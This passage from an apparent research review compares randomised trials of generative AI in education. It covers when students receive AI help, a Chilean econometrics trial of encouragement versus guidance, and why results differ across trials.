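Trying first and then seeing an explanation raised scores by roughly 15 points. Trying first without an explanation made little difference, as did seeing an explanation before trying. During practice, people who saw the answer first got 85% to 90% right, while those who tried first got 30% to 40%, so anyone judging by practice scores would again have chosen the wrong method.

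Other studies offer little evidence on timing. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students who got AI help only after their own attempt averaged 5.67 on a later test, compared with 4.75 for students who had the help from the start. The comparison involves 35 students, 20 of whom the researchers had selected to match the other groups' pretest scores. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.1 points.

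### Encouragement and guidance in a Chilean course

Researchers can randomise a suggestion to use AI, or advice on how to use it, even when they can't control access. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, randomised both in an undergraduate econometrics course in Chile between August and December 2025. He built an assistant on ChatGPT using ten semesters of course materials, and every student could open it through the course website.

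Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails about how to use it. The emails advised students to treat the assistant as a tutor that reasons step by step, gave them prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told them to check its answers.

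| | Encouragement (303 students) | Guidance (289 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported using the assistant, control group | 51% | 49% |
| Change in reported use | +11 points | +11 points |
| Change in exam score, in standard deviations | 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.28) | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) |

Guidance raised the final exam score by about 3.5 points out of 100 and the pass rate from 65% to 78%. Among business students, whose exam had written problems and multiple-choice questions, the gain came from the written problems. The effect may be larger for students who read the advice, because 35% of the control group had also seen it, often through classmates. Dividing the effect by the difference in exposure between the two groups, as in the hospital trial, gives about 0.39 standard deviations.

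Gallegos concludes that learning gains come less from adopting the assistant than from guidance on how to use it. The midterm result is weak evidence for the first half of that claim. Suppose using the assistant raised a student's score by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. Encouragement raised use by only 11 percentage points, so it would have raised the average score by

0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

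which is about what Gallegos found. The trial shows that a few encouraging messages did little for the class as a whole, but it can't tell whether the assistant helped the extra students who used it.

The study also does not show that guidance worked better than encouragement. The difference between the two effects is about 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The interventions also came before different exams, and students had more reason to study for the final.

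Guidance may have worked by changing how students used the assistant. The share who described their use as tutor-like rose by about 10 percentage points, but the evidence for this increase is borderline. The answers are also hard to interpret, because 62% of the control group described their use as tutor-like even though only 49% said they had used the assistant at all. Some students may have been thinking of other chatbots, since 95% of the control group used some AI tool to study.

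Alternatively, the emails may just have been good study advice. Working through practice questions and checking the answers would help even students who never opened the assistant. Gallegos accepts that his estimates capture the effect of the whole package of guidance. Sending the control group the same study advice without mentioning AI would have isolated the part of the effect that depends on the assistant.

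### Why AI helped in some trials and did harm in others

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports another positive result, from the trial that gave undergraduates a ChatGPT account. The 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI, mostly GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. An earlier version of the paper compared its results with four similar studies, whose estimates ranged from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, in the Turkish school, to a gain of 0.42.

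| Trial | Main help from the AI | Control group | Time before the test | Unaided score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GPT Base) | Solutions on request, about half of them wrong | Textbook and notes | Same lesson | Lower |
| Fractions (GPT-5) | Correct answers on request | Own attempts, with solutions after mistakes | None | Lower |
| Mathematics hints (ChatGPT 3.5) | Checked worked solutions | Answers on request | None | Higher |
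| Cover letters | A finished letter | Own attempt and one suggestion | Minutes, then a day | Higher |
| Unfamiliar topic (mostly GPT-4o) | Explanations and drafts | Reading and web search | Minutes, then a week | Higher |

All five trials tested people soon after practice, and some found gains while others found losses, so the delay before the test can't explain the difference. Where researchers tested people again later, the gains remained, though they were smaller after a week. None of these trials followed people long enough to show whether the gains last for months.

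Worked solutions and explanations helped people learn mathematics, so the subject isn't the problem either. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) also cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in undergraduate physics, in which a purpose-built AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

People who make less effort don't always learn less. Those who only read an AI-written letter made the least effort of any group in their experiment, yet learned more than people who practised alone. But practising alone had taught people almost nothing about cover letters, so skipping it made little difference. People may learn much more from practice in mathematics. Neither the school trial nor the fraction experiments had a group that skipped practice, which would be cheap to add, so they can't show how much less people learned because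 they let the AI do the work.

What the AI supplies matters. The two experiments on mathematics help randomly gave people either answers alone or answers with explanations, and the explanations helped, at least when people had tried the problem first. This fits the fraction experiments of Liu and colleagues, where most people said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers. However, GPT-5 would also have explained its answers if asked, so it isn't enough to make explanations available if people don't read them. The Turkish students could earn marks by copying, while people shown a finished letter had nothing to do except read it.

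In the trial with unfamiliar topics, students who asked ChatGPT for explanations did better a week later than those who had it write their essays, but the students chose how to use it. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found no significant overall effect of access in two experiments, and a long-term decline in a field study where students used AI in place of their own work. The Chilean trial is more informative because it randomised advice about how to use AI, though that advice may also have improved how students worked without it.

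The remaining explanation is that people can use a cover letter as a template for the next one, but can't do the same with the answer to a fraction problem. Lira and colleagues suggest something similar when they warn that their results may not extend to mathematics or programming. None of these trials tested this explanation by varying how much of an example people could reuse. Researchers could show everyone the same AI-written cover letter, then randomly assign them to write either another cover letter or something with a different layout, such as a complaint to a landlord. If the benefit disappeared for the complaint, people had probably learned a template rather than the five principles.
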